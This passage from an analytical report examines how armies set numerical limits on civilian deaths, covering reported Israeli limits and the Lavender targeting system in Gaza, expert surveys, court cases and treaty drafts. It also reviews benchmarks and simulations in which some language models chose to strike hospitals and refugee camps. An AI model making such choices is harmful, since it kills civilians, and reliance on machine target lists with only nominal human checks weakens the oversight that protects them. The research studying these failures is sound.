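In Ramadi, a higher value might apply to a single city block for a few hours. Some of this variation is consistent with the law, since a more important target can justify more harm. But the retired officer also said that the value depended on how sensitive local people were to foreign troops, which is a political consideration. The numbers are therefore poor evidence of what the proportionality rule permits.

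The Pentagon removed the values from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them "to be either effective or useful". Garlasco said that a broader practice called civilian harm mitigation, which included training, casualty tracking and investigations, had replaced them. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023) set out policy on civilian harm for most operations involving the use of force. By March 2025, *The Pentagon is About to Make a Big Mistake on Civilian Harm* (Finkelstein, 2025) was warning about the cuts to that work.

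One weakness of the cut-off values was that they relied on accurate estimates of civilian deaths. Garlasco recalled that planners in 2003 used old census figures. In March 2017, a US aircraft bombed two snipers on the second floor of a building in west Mosul. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that he would not have approved it if he had known. If the estimate was zero, even a cut-off value of one would not have stopped the strike.

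### The limits reported in Gaza

*Lavender*, an investigation +972 Magazine published with the Hebrew news site Local Call in April 2024, gave the first detailed account of Israel's limits. It is named after an AI system that marks people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Sources said that the army relied on the system almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that it marked up to 37,000 Palestinians.

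Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told reporters that the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for every junior operative Lavender marked, according to Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*. In earlier conflicts, the army had authorised no civilian deaths in assassinations of low-ranking militants. Nordot reported that the army authorised as many as 100 civilian deaths to kill a Hamas commander, as in a strike that flattened an apartment block on 31 October 2023.

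*Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (The New York Times, December 2024) reached similar conclusions from a larger set of sources. Patrick Kingsley and other reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. They found that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel, the military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, officers could previously risk five civilian lives and, on rare occasions, ten. Senior commanders sometimes approved strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew could endanger more than 100 people.

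The two accounts differ slightly on the earlier limits but agree closely on the new one. The agreement matters because most of the evidence comes from anonymous insiders.

Gersten said that the US value was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. If the reports are right, Israel accepted at least half as many civilian deaths for a junior Hamas member as the United States did for bin Laden.

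### How the army counted civilians

A limit of 20 civilian deaths restrains an officer only if someone can estimate how many people are in the building. According to Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct. 7* (2024), the Israeli army turned to a new AI system to find targets after it had used up its list of vetted ones. It began to assess civilian presence with statistical models based on mobile phone use, instead of the detailed surveillance used in earlier campaigns. It also fired fewer "roof knocks", the warning shots meant to make residents leave.

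Such a model could miss people who have moved into a building for shelter. Suppose, in an invented example, that phone use in a district has fallen to a quarter of its usual level, so the model assumes that a quarter of the residents remain. It estimates that a building that normally houses 40 people now holds ten, which puts a strike on it within a limit of 20 civilian deaths. But if relatives from other districts have taken shelter there, the building might hold 60. Fortune (2024) reports that, according to +972's sources, some of the army's systems often gave inaccurate estimates of how many other people were in a target's building.

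The army tended to bomb junior operatives at home. Because these targets were of low value, it routinely used unguided bombs, which were likely to harm more civilians, even though a less valuable target justifies less civilian harm under the proportionality rule.

Airwars, a conflict monitor in London, documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. Fortune suggests that how the army used Lavender's output may explain some of the nearly 15,000 Palestinian deaths in the first six weeks. The totals are consistent with that, but they do not show how many deaths were due to the limits rather than to the number of bombs, errors in the estimates or Hamas's presence among civilians.

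### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. According to the Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll*, the military said it had "consistently been employing means and methods that adhere to the rules of law", and that Hamas embeds itself among civilians and makes no effort to follow the law of war. A senior officer said the leadership had changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat. In response to the earlier reports about Lavender, the military had also cited the legal test of whether the harm is "excessive in relation to the military advantage".

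A higher limit is not unlawful in itself, because the law sets no number and a change in the military situation can change the advantage of an attack. But a threat to the whole country does not make every target more valuable. The advantage must be "concrete and direct", and killing one junior operative at home may do very little to remove the threat. The military's case would be strongest if officers weighed each strike separately and treated 20 only as an outer limit.

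### Twenty seconds of human approval

Accounts of how officers approved targets make that doubtful, at least for the early weeks. In the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices, spending about 20 seconds checking that each target was male before authorising a bombing.

That check is a very weak test of distinction, since being male doesn't make someone a fighter, and it does not address proportionality. In 20 seconds, an officer cannot assess what a particular man's death would contribute to the campaign, or whether his family will leave in the morning. Because a limit on civilian deaths was already in force, the officer had no practical need to assess either.

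*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the Israeli tools served speed more than accuracy. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue that decision-support systems formally preserve human authority, but that time pressure and opaque software can leave people with little role in the decision. Some rules for autonomous weapons also don't apply to such systems. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* points out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy does not cover them.

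An autonomous weapon with a limit of 20 civilian deaths would remove even the 20-second check. But its handling of proportionality might be much like the process that +972's sources described, because there too most of the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage happened before anyone looked at the target.

### From a trigger for review to a permission

Under a review threshold, a senior commander considers the strikes above it, and a junior officer can approve the rest. A strike below the threshold can still be disproportionate, but the junior officer is busy, has a number from headquarters and will probably face no questions for staying under it. The officer can easily come to treat exemption from review as permission to strike.

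Senior review of strikes above the limit may not correct this. Gersten said that when he asked General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, for permission to exceed the limit, Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". This is one officer's recollection, and he may have asked only when he had a good case. Still, if superiors approve every request, review does little more than delay strikes.

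A commander who accepts 15 civilian deaths to kill one particular leader is judging a single attack, but an army that accepts 15 for every junior operative on a list of thousands has adopted a policy, and the value of each target no longer affects the limit. The same limit would apply to a man who commands a rocket team and a man who joined last month and guards a warehouse.

A limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike, applied to each of the 37,000 people Lavender marked, would permit 555,000 civilian deaths, about a quarter of Gaza's population. This shows that a limit on each strike places almost no limit on the total, and that nobody could have arrived at the policy by asking whether its full consequences would be proportionate. The figure is not an estimate of what the army intended or did.

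The political scientist Neta Crawford separates genuine accidents from "systemic" collateral damage, which results from an organisation's rules, procedures and training (discussed in Devitt, 2022). Armies tend to treat systemic deaths as accidents or as a natural part of war, although decisions at headquarters helped to cause them. A numerical limit is a clear example of such a decision, and it is easier to trace because someone had to choose the number.

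### Woodcock and Dorsey on how commanders reason

Two legal scholars argue that such tools change the judgement they are supposed to support. *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard* (Woodcock, 2023) discusses programs that recommend a decision and programs that only supply information for one.

Woodcock argues, for three reasons, that a program is unfit to recommend whether an attack is proportionate. It compares the attack with patterns in its training data, while a commander must judge the attack in its own circumstances. It works by measurement, although civilian harm and military advantage have no common measure. And it cannot value human life, which Woodcock sees as part of the judgement. The last reason would exclude any machine, even one whose answers matched those of good commanders. Someone who cares only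 about the number of civilians killed would reject that reason, but Woodcock replies that the law also demands a certain quality of decision-making.

The argument about information is closer to what happened in Gaza. If a program that counts civilians near a target was trained on data from operations that treated armed men of a certain age as fighters, it may leave such men out of the count. The commander then sees a low figure, weighs it conscientiously and misjudges whether the attack is proportionate. If the program's figure cannot be explained, the commander may be unable to detect the error or justify the attack afterwards.

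Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, connects the numbers to the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the US military used in Vietnam to measure its progress in controlling the countryside. The system's seemingly objective figures rested on subjective reports and manipulated data. Dorsey sees the same mistake in later targeting tools, the belief that what cannot be counted does not matter.

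The cut-off value also causes what psychologists call anchoring, in which the first number people see pulls their later judgements towards it. An officer with a limit of 20 in mind may see an estimate of 12 deaths as moderate, but might have found it shocking without the limit. Dorsey also argues that limits reverse the order the law requires, in which an attacker first takes every feasible precaution and only then weighs the harm that remains. If 20 deaths already have approval, a strike expected to kill 12 passes at once, and the officer has less reason to wait until the family goes out.

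Dorsey also warns that commanders who rely on software may lose the skill to judge without it, and cites a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after using AI support. Medicine is quite different from targeting, and a better test would have commanders judge the same strikes with and without a threshold. Anchoring may help to explain why officers in Gaza accepted the higher limit so readily, but it is not needed to explain the increase itself, which the leadership made deliberately and within hours.

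Dorsey's remedies include pauses for deliberation and training based on past cases instead of thresholds. Both would slow targeting, as intended, so an army that adopted these tools for speed may not want either remedy.

### The case for explicit limits

Some human rights advocates have defended the cut-off value. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that it was a "forcing mechanism" that made the military discuss how many civilian casualties were acceptable before entering a theatre. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that civilians fare better when the number is lower. He thought pilots and commanders far from the ground particularly needed such a check. Low values tend to come with other forms of restraint, so the number may not be the only reason civilians fare better.

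A low limit can prevent strikes. In 2014, US commanders identified seven buildings that Islamic State used as headquarters in Raqqa. The buildings were lawful targets, but Military Times reported that commanders put them off limits because they could not destroy them without killing or wounding bystanders. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, complained that the limit of zero went far beyond what the law required and gave the enemy more time to commit atrocities. His complaint is evidence that the limit restrained the air campaign.

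Explicit limits can also make officers more consistent, because those facing similar strikes have the same authority. And a written limit is easier to criticise, or to make stricter, than the private instincts of many officers.

Supporters of the software make a similar claim. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, summarise their case that AI could make operations more accurate and improve compliance with the law. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) adds that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, while an AI system can record the information it used and the options it rejected. Investigators could use that record to hold a commander responsible.

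A record of a proportionality judgement would need to include the expected harm, the expected advantage and the reason for accepting that harm for that advantage. A log that reads "estimate 12, limit 20, approved" contains only the expected harm, and even that figure is of limited use unless someone later finds out how many people died. The New York Times found that the Israeli military routinely failed to carry out such post-strike reviews. Garlasco said that ground investigations took place during the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan but stopped in 2015.

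## Do experts or AI models judge proportionality consistently?

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers proposed a scoring program that would learn to weigh harm against advantage from people's ratings of possible attacks. Testing such a program requires a set of attacks with agreed answers. Both training and testing assume that competent people with the same facts will reach roughly the same verdict.

### An experiment with a headquarters and an air base

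*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested that assumption on 1,483 people: 289 academics from 11 countries who worked on the law or ethics of war, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 members of the American public. The officers had served for 17 years on average, and 62 per cent had combat experience. About 70 per cent of the academics said they were qualified to join an official investigation.

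Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*, give the two scenarios. In both, State B has invaded State A without justification, and the war has lasted two weeks. In one scenario, State A's army can bomb the enemy's general headquarters, which would considerably weaken the enemy's ability to run the war. In the other, it can bomb a fairly small air base, one of three, which would reduce enemy air strikes in that area. Both targets are next to a densely populated district, and the chance to attack will probably be gone tomorrow. The researchers told participants to assume that no less harmful attack would bring the same advantage, so participants could set aside the duty to minimise harm and judge only whether the harm would be excessive.

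Participants first said whether each target was legitimate. Those who said yes could then allow the attack only if no civilians would die, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians would die, or name the highest number of civilian deaths they would accept. They could also decline to answer.

The experts largely agreed on the first question, which concerns distinction. Among the academics, 91 per cent accepted the headquarters as a target and 89 per cent accepted the air base, compared with 97 and 95 per cent of the officers. Most experts who went on to the question about deaths also avoided the two extreme answers, while the public divided fairly evenly among the three options. But the numbers of deaths the experts named varied enormously.

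| Group | Headquarters: median deaths accepted (middle half of answers) | Air base: median deaths accepted (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) |
| American public | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) |

These figures cover only the people who named a number, including 66 academics in the headquarters case. A quarter of those academics set the limit at 50 deaths or fewer, and a quarter set it at 500 or more. Between a quarter and a half of them would allow the attack if it would kill 200 civilians. Two of them picked at random would therefore disagree about that attack between 37.5 and 50 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if each answered by tossing a coin.

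The comparison with distinction is slightly unfair, because a yes-or-no question leaves less room for disagreement than a request for a number. A headquarters and an air base are also easy cases for distinction, and a hotel that soldiers sometimes use would probably have divided the experts more.

### Whether expertise or nationality narrowed the spread

Expertise helped people understand the rule but did little to make them agree on numbers. On average, academics and officers accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the rule requires, while the public showed no reliable difference. For the headquarters, the 75th-percentile answer was ten times the 25th-percentile answer among academics and the public, and about seven times among officers. Lawyers, philosophers and political scientists gave broadly similar answers, as did officers with and without combat experience.

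Nationality mattered more. Americans accepted more deaths than the other experts and disagreed more among themselves. For the headquarters, the middle half of the American officers' answers spanned 950 deaths, compared with 83 for the Israeli officers. The gap between American academics and the rest was similar, with ranges of 935 and 115 deaths.

Statman and colleagues divided each range by the group's median answer and treated a result above 1 as too much disagreement. Every group was above 1 for both targets. The lowest result was 1.15, for academics from outside the United States judging the headquarters, and the highest was 5.43, for American officers judging the same target. The researchers suggest that people distinguish less finely between large numbers than between small ones, so a group that accepts more deaths will also give more scattered answers. This can explain only part of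 the gap, because dividing by the median would have removed the difference if the spread had grown in proportion to the numbers.

The Israeli officers' caution may also be a poor predictor of what they would do in war. They answered the questionnaire years before their army loosened its rules at the start of the war in Gaza, and officers under orders may approve strikes that they would reject in a questionnaire.

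The researchers also varied three things that should not matter: the order of the scenarios, whether the attack was in the past or the future, and whether the text mentioned 30 civilian deaths. At least one of these affected the academics and the public, but the researchers found no such effect among officers. This is weak evidence against Dorsey's worry about anchoring, because the estimate for officers was imprecise and a figure in a questionnaire has less influence than a limit set by headquarters.

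Knowing the result of an attack may distort ratings too. A rater who knows that 30 people died may find it hard to judge only what the attacker could have expected. In *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, Broude and Levy (2019) designed an experiment to look for this bias in laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience. A developer collecting ratings of past strikes could reduce the risk by hiding the outcomes from the raters.

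### Why the experts disagreed

Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who comments on the experiment in the 2019 report, offers three causes for the disagreement: the rule is vague, people have conflicting moral intuitions about killing civilians, and participants may have estimated the military advantage differently. The last cause matters a lot for a machine. Participants were told that bombing the headquarters has considerable strategic value, but not how many days it would take off the war or how many soldiers it would save. Two participants could apply the same moral standard and still name very different numbers if one imagined the enemy's army collapsing and the other imagined a week of confusion.

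More detailed scenarios would reduce the disagreement if most of it came from such guesses, but the experiment cannot separate this cause from the other two. A follow-up could state the expected advantage as soldiers' lives saved, or ask participants to estimate it before they named a number, and then check how much disagreement remained. Kremnitzer recommends expressing the advantage as lives saved wherever possible. He also suggests asking how many deaths among one's own civilians would seem justified if the enemy would gain a similar advantage.

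The legal scholar Amichai Cohen thinks people who look for a number misunderstand the rule. He argues that the wording is deliberately vague, and that civilians get most of their protection from the duties to gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards. A machine could carry out parts of this procedure. But if it chose its own targets, someone or something would still have to decide whether to fire when every precaution was complete and some civilians remained at risk.

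Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan would keep the rule. They say that experts can reliably identify attacks in which the harm is tiny or enormous compared with the advantage, but that most attacks lie between those extremes. They suggest that armies might refrain from attacking in doubtful cases when a war does not threaten the state's existence. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes treating proportionality as a matter of virtue ethics, which focuses on the decision-maker's character. Such a standard would be even harder to turn into labels for training data, since two commanders of good character might choose differently.

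### Gotovina and the shortage of court cases

A developer could instead look for correct answers in court judgments, but there are very few. Cohen says international courts have convicted defendants of breaching proportionality in only a handful of cases, all of which also involved a failure to take precautions. He says no court has convicted anyone for excessive harm alone.

The case of Ante Gotovina shows how little a developer can learn from even a long trial. Gotovina commanded Croatian forces in the south of the Krajina region during Operation Storm, the 1995 offensive against Serb forces there. In April 2011, the trial judges found that Croatian artillery had unlawfully shelled civilians in four towns as part of a plan to drive out the Serb population. They sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison, according to the International Crimes Database's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen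 Markač*.

Much of that finding depended on where the shells had landed. If a shell fell within 200 metres of a military target, the trial judges accepted that the gunners had aimed at the target. They treated any impact further away as evidence of an unlawful attack. The appeal judges rejected this standard in November 2012 (ruling extracted in Voudouri, *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, for the ICRC's casebook). One witness had put the error of a Croatian gun at 70 to 75 metres, another had given 18 to 60 metres for similar weapons, and a third 400 metres, but nobody had suggested 200. The trial judges had also not adjusted for wind, air temperature or the greater distances from which some of the guns had fired.

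The choice of margin had large consequences. Gotovina's lawyers argued that only 13 of the impacts would have fallen outside a 400-metre margin. The appeal court found the remaining evidence too weak and acquitted him, with two judges dissenting. One of them, Carmel Agius, asked how artillery accurate enough to hit a moving police car could miss fixed targets by hundreds of metres.

The 200-metre standard concerned distinction, because the trial judges used it to infer what the gunners were aiming at. They made a separate finding on proportionality. Croatian forces had shelled parts of the town of Knin where Milan Martić, the leader of the Krajina Serbs, might have been, and the judges found the risk to civilians excessive compared with the military advantage. The appeal judges gave this finding little weight, noting that Martić was a lawful target and that the trial court had not concretely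 assessed the military advantage or made any findings on damage or casualties.

The last of these criticisms is hard to reconcile with a rule about expected harm. But the appeal judges did not rule that the shelling was proportionate either. As a training example, the case therefore lacks a figure for harm, an assessment of advantage and a final answer.

The 200-metre standard is more useful to engineers because it shows that a court can reject an unexplained threshold. The appeal judges objected because the trial judges had not tied the number to the evidence, not because they had used a number. A court could also ask what evidence supports the threshold p in the Dutch model or the value Zając would assign to a tank.

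Kremnitzer proposes mock trials to make up for the missing case law. Experienced commanders, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges would work through different situations. These trials could produce reasoned decisions, which would be much more informative than ratings alone. A developer would still need several panels to hear each case, because the experiment suggests that panels might disagree.

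### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical difficulty

The Pentagon is funding a more systematic approach. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts under its ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). The programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a proposed use of an autonomous system is, and how ready a given system is to handle it. The research teams are developing benchmarks, not weapons or the software to control them (*Wanted*, Military & Aerospace Electronics). DARPA asked bidders for a breakdown of the relevant ethical values, ways to measure them and a prototype evaluation system.

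The Virginia company COVAR won one contract, worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales won another, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). Peggy Wu, a research scientist at the defence company RTX, told The New Republic that doubt in a machine is "really more like probability", and that considering alternative actions quickly becomes very demanding to compute. The programme's scores do not appear to be public.

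Measuring how difficult a proportionality judgement is may be more achievable than measuring whether it is correct. A benchmark could measure difficulty by how much experts' answers vary, so that an attack on which 95 per cent of them agreed would count as easy and one that split them evenly would count as hard. This would not require correct answers to the hard cases. Testing whether a weapon is ready for use would require them, because a tester cannot say that it handled a hard case well without first deciding what it should have done.

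### Tests of language models

Armed forces are also considering using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for planning and decision support. Researchers have begun to test these models on the law of war, but most tests measure knowledge of the rules or compliance with distinction.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 AI models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. Three families of AI models wrote the questions from official US military documents, and people checked them. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 per cent for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing among the three options.

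One sample question describes a strike that will probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a "significant" military advantage. It asks for the main constraint on the attack, and the correct option restates the proportionality rule, so a model can answer correctly without judging whether 15 casualties are excessive. The sample question in the "Proportionality and Necessity" category is about a different rule, also called proportionality, which limits how much force a unit may use in self-defence. High scores on such questions show that a model can recognise the law. The academics in the experiment could do that too, but they still disagreed about how to apply it.

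*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the judgement itself. The researchers built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked nine models to recommend a course of action. Some scenarios involve proportionality, and others involve human shields, cultural sites or military targets next to protected buildings. Two military law experts annotated each scenario. The researchers then counted how often a model's recommendation complied with the law and, separately, how often the model named the applicable legal constraints.

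The leading closed models mostly complied with the law, but small models designed to run on battlefield hardware broke it in nearly 70 per cent of cases. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers removed information from the scenarios or compressed the models to save memory. Asking a model to reason step by step reduced violations. An autonomous weapon that has lost its data link may have to rely on a small model and incomplete information.

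A compliance score that combines all these dilemmas does not show how well a model judges proportionality. A model might never strike a hospital and still accept far too many civilian deaths when striking a tank. The proportionality results also depend on how the two experts labelled the scenarios. Their labels are probably sound where the harm is plainly excessive, but in closer cases a "violation" may mean only that the model disagreed with these two experts and might have agreed with two others.

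### Drinkall's simulated wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined what models choose to attack, rather than what they know about the law. In each simulation, one language model played all six fictional countries facing an air war. On each of 14 turns, each country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armies and may be lawful targets.

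Drinkall ran 90 simulations, 30 for each of three models, with every simulation set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

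Even for LLaMA-3.1, strikes on civilian targets made up little more than 1 per cent of the 252 actions that the six countries could take in a simulation, but no commander could lawfully order such a strike. The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian targets struck was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, and the region made little difference.

The count of civilian targets only partly measures distinction. The list of actions already labelled hospitals as such, so the test measured whether the model would choose to bomb one, but not whether it could recognise one.

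Drinkall also measured the models' tolerance for civilian harm. Each civilian or dual-use target had a fixed number of expected deaths, based on three past attacks. The number was 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station, 86 for a refugee camp and 221 for a residential city. The average number of expected deaths per strike was 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Across all three models, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

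This measure mixes proportionality with distinction. The five dual-use targets have an average value of 14 deaths, and the five civilian targets average about 136. Suppose a model makes 20 strikes on typical dual-use targets, for an average of 14. If it replaces two of them with typical civilian targets, the average rises to about 26. The model would appear much more tolerant of incidental harm, although the only change was that it had started deliberately attacking civilians.

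The measure also leaves out civilian harm from strikes on military targets, which is the central case for proportionality. These strikes have no casualty value, so bombing a command bunker beside an apartment block adds nothing to the score. The simulation also assigns no military advantage to any target, so it cannot show whether a model accepts more harm for a more important target, as the human experts did.

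Drinkall says the results are for comparing models and provide no baseline for acceptable behaviour, and that offering the models so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. Drinkall also describes a 2025 test in which Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful targeting orders and counted refusals. That method works best when the order is clearly unlawful, so it again suits distinction better than proportionality. The three models in Drinkall's simulations are several generations old by late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models, but the measurement problems would apply to any model.

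A better test of how models judge proportionality would use the same method as the experiment on people. Researchers could vary the expected deaths while keeping the target and surroundings the same, and find the point at which a model stopped recommending the attack. They could then raise or lower the military advantage to see whether that point moved, and repeat each case to see whether the model's answers were consistent. The results could be compared directly with human answers, though they would not show that the stopping point was right.

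### No standard to encode, or too much human error

The disagreement among experts can support two opposite conclusions about machines, one of which is that there is nothing to encode. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan describes a coefficient that would convert military value into permitted civilian deaths, and says "Nobody can actually say what this number should be". The Dutch model's threshold p closely resembles that coefficient.

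This conclusion is too strong if it means that the rule has no content. Experts agree that a more valuable target can justify more harm, and they can identify attacks that are clearly proportionate or clearly disproportionate. A programmer could encode both points. But the evidence does not support a single, precise limit for the cases in between, which a weapon would need to make all its own decisions.

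The other conclusion is that people are unreliable and a consistent machine would be an improvement. In *The Problem with Proportionality in War*, Quist quotes the psychologist Paul Slovic and Amichai Cohen, who warn that gut instinct and emotion can cut deliberation short. If two families live beside identical targets, it is hard to defend bombing one home and sparing the other only because different officers were on duty. A machine that applied the same limit to both strikes would at least treat the families alike.

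Combining many people's answers can also cancel out random errors, but only if the answers are scattered around a correct one. If people disagree because they value civilian lives differently, combining their answers produces a compromise between moral views, and the result depends largely on the method used. Developers often train software to minimise the squared error of its predictions, which moves those predictions towards the mean of the human answers. For the headquarters, the academics' mean was 2,027 deaths, because a few people named huge numbers, while their median was 125. The officers' mean was 11,448 and their median was 50. If one developer used the officers' mean and another used their median, they could build two perfectly consistent weapons whose limits differed by a factor of more than 200.

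Consistency also makes a bad limit more dangerous, because every copy of a program will make the same mistake. Officers using their own judgement will differ, and some will refuse strikes that others would approve. Software can also be inconsistent. In Drinkall's simulations, LLaMA-3.1 attacked civilian targets in two-thirds of the runs and avoided them in the rest, although only the region in the scenario changed.

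A developer could have the software predict what share of experts would reject an attack, instead of averaging their judgements, and let the weapon fire only if that share was very small. This would avoid the need for one correct answer, but somebody would still have to choose the experts and set the largest acceptable share of objections. It would also be very restrictive, because at 60 expected deaths, at least a quarter of the academics who named a number would have refused to bomb the headquarters, the more valuable of the two targets.

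## How states have handled proportionality in the treaty talks

Experts do not agree on how much civilian harm is excessive, but states could settle part of the question by treaty, for instance by limiting where a weapon may operate. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

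### From the guiding principles to a draft text

Diplomats and specialists first met informally, from 2014 to 2016. The members then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* follows the group's work. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, affirming that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans stay responsible for using them, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". They also advised policymakers not to treat the technology as human.

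The principles do not name proportionality or distinction, and cover both rules only by affirming the law that includes them. The group's report of the same year, which the ICRC quotes, added that human judgement is "essential" for lawful use, but did not specify which judgements a person has to make, or when.

In 2023 the members asked the group to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected the proposals in a "rolling text" that he revised after each round. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, gives distinction its own prohibition, against making civilians or civilian objects "the object of an attack by LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapons systems). It mentions proportionality only in the phrase "distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack". One clause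 requires users to comply with all three, and the next requires enough human judgement and control to ensure that they do.

States could easily have written a matching prohibition for proportionality by copying it from Additional Protocol I. Leaving it out makes little legal difference, since both rules bind states anyway and the clause on distinction mostly repeats existing law. But the words "excessive" and "military advantage" do not appear in the text, so a designer who read it would not learn that expected civilian harm has to be weighed against the anticipated military advantage.

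The text's practical measures are more useful. Under them, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects. They should also ensure that someone can switch the weapon off in time, or that it disables itself.

Another measure would stop the system from significantly changing its own "mission parameters" without human intervention. If a limit on civilian casualties counts as one, the measure would rule out Schmitt's idea of software that raises the limit when it finds several tanks together. It would not affect Zając's basic scheme, in which only people change the limit.

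### The law binds people, so the weapon need not judge

The draft also states that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The US Defense Department has long argued this in its *Law of War Manual*. In its view, the rules on distinction and proportionality bind persons, so the law does not require a weapon to make legal determinations, even one whose software selects and engages targets.

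This fits the wording of Additional Protocol I. It is also a reply to critics who argue that an autonomous weapon must be unlawful because no software can judge whether civilian harm would be excessive, since a torpedo cannot make that judgement either and navies may still lawfully fire one.

A designer who accepts this position can leave out Arkin's necessity table and the Dutch group's threshold p. But the commander who releases a weapon on Monday to hunt tanks near the bridge still has to judge the attack. To do that, the commander needs to know how long the weapon will stay active, how reliably it keeps to its area, how often it mistakes a lorry for a tank, and what its warhead would do to an apartment block. Most of this information can come only from the designer and the testers, who would have to measure error rates in battle-like conditions and build in limits that the commander can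 set.

If they don't, the position is much weaker. Under the law, commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them, so a poorly documented weapon could cause excessive harm that no commander could have foreseen. The duty to take precautions gives some protection, since a commander who knows that the weapon is poorly understood should hesitate to release it, but it doesn't specify how much testing by the manufacturer is enough.

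### Directive 3000.09

The United States addresses some of these requirements in a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. FAS reported that the original 2012 version aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Its definition of an unintended engagement includes unacceptable collateral damage, beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow. The directive therefore treats excessive harm as a type of failure that engineers should make less likely, but it gives no measure of how much collateral damage is unacceptable.

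The 2023 revision lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24 and added a working group and a flowchart for officials. According to Breaking Defense, it imposed no major new limits on development.

The directive is under revision again. President Trump ordered an update in a memorandum, NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, as Democratic senator Ruben Gallego noted in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Gallego, 2026). The Pentagon had 90 days, until early September, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the memorandum as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The government had published no new version by late September, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's summary of a Washington Post report, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026).

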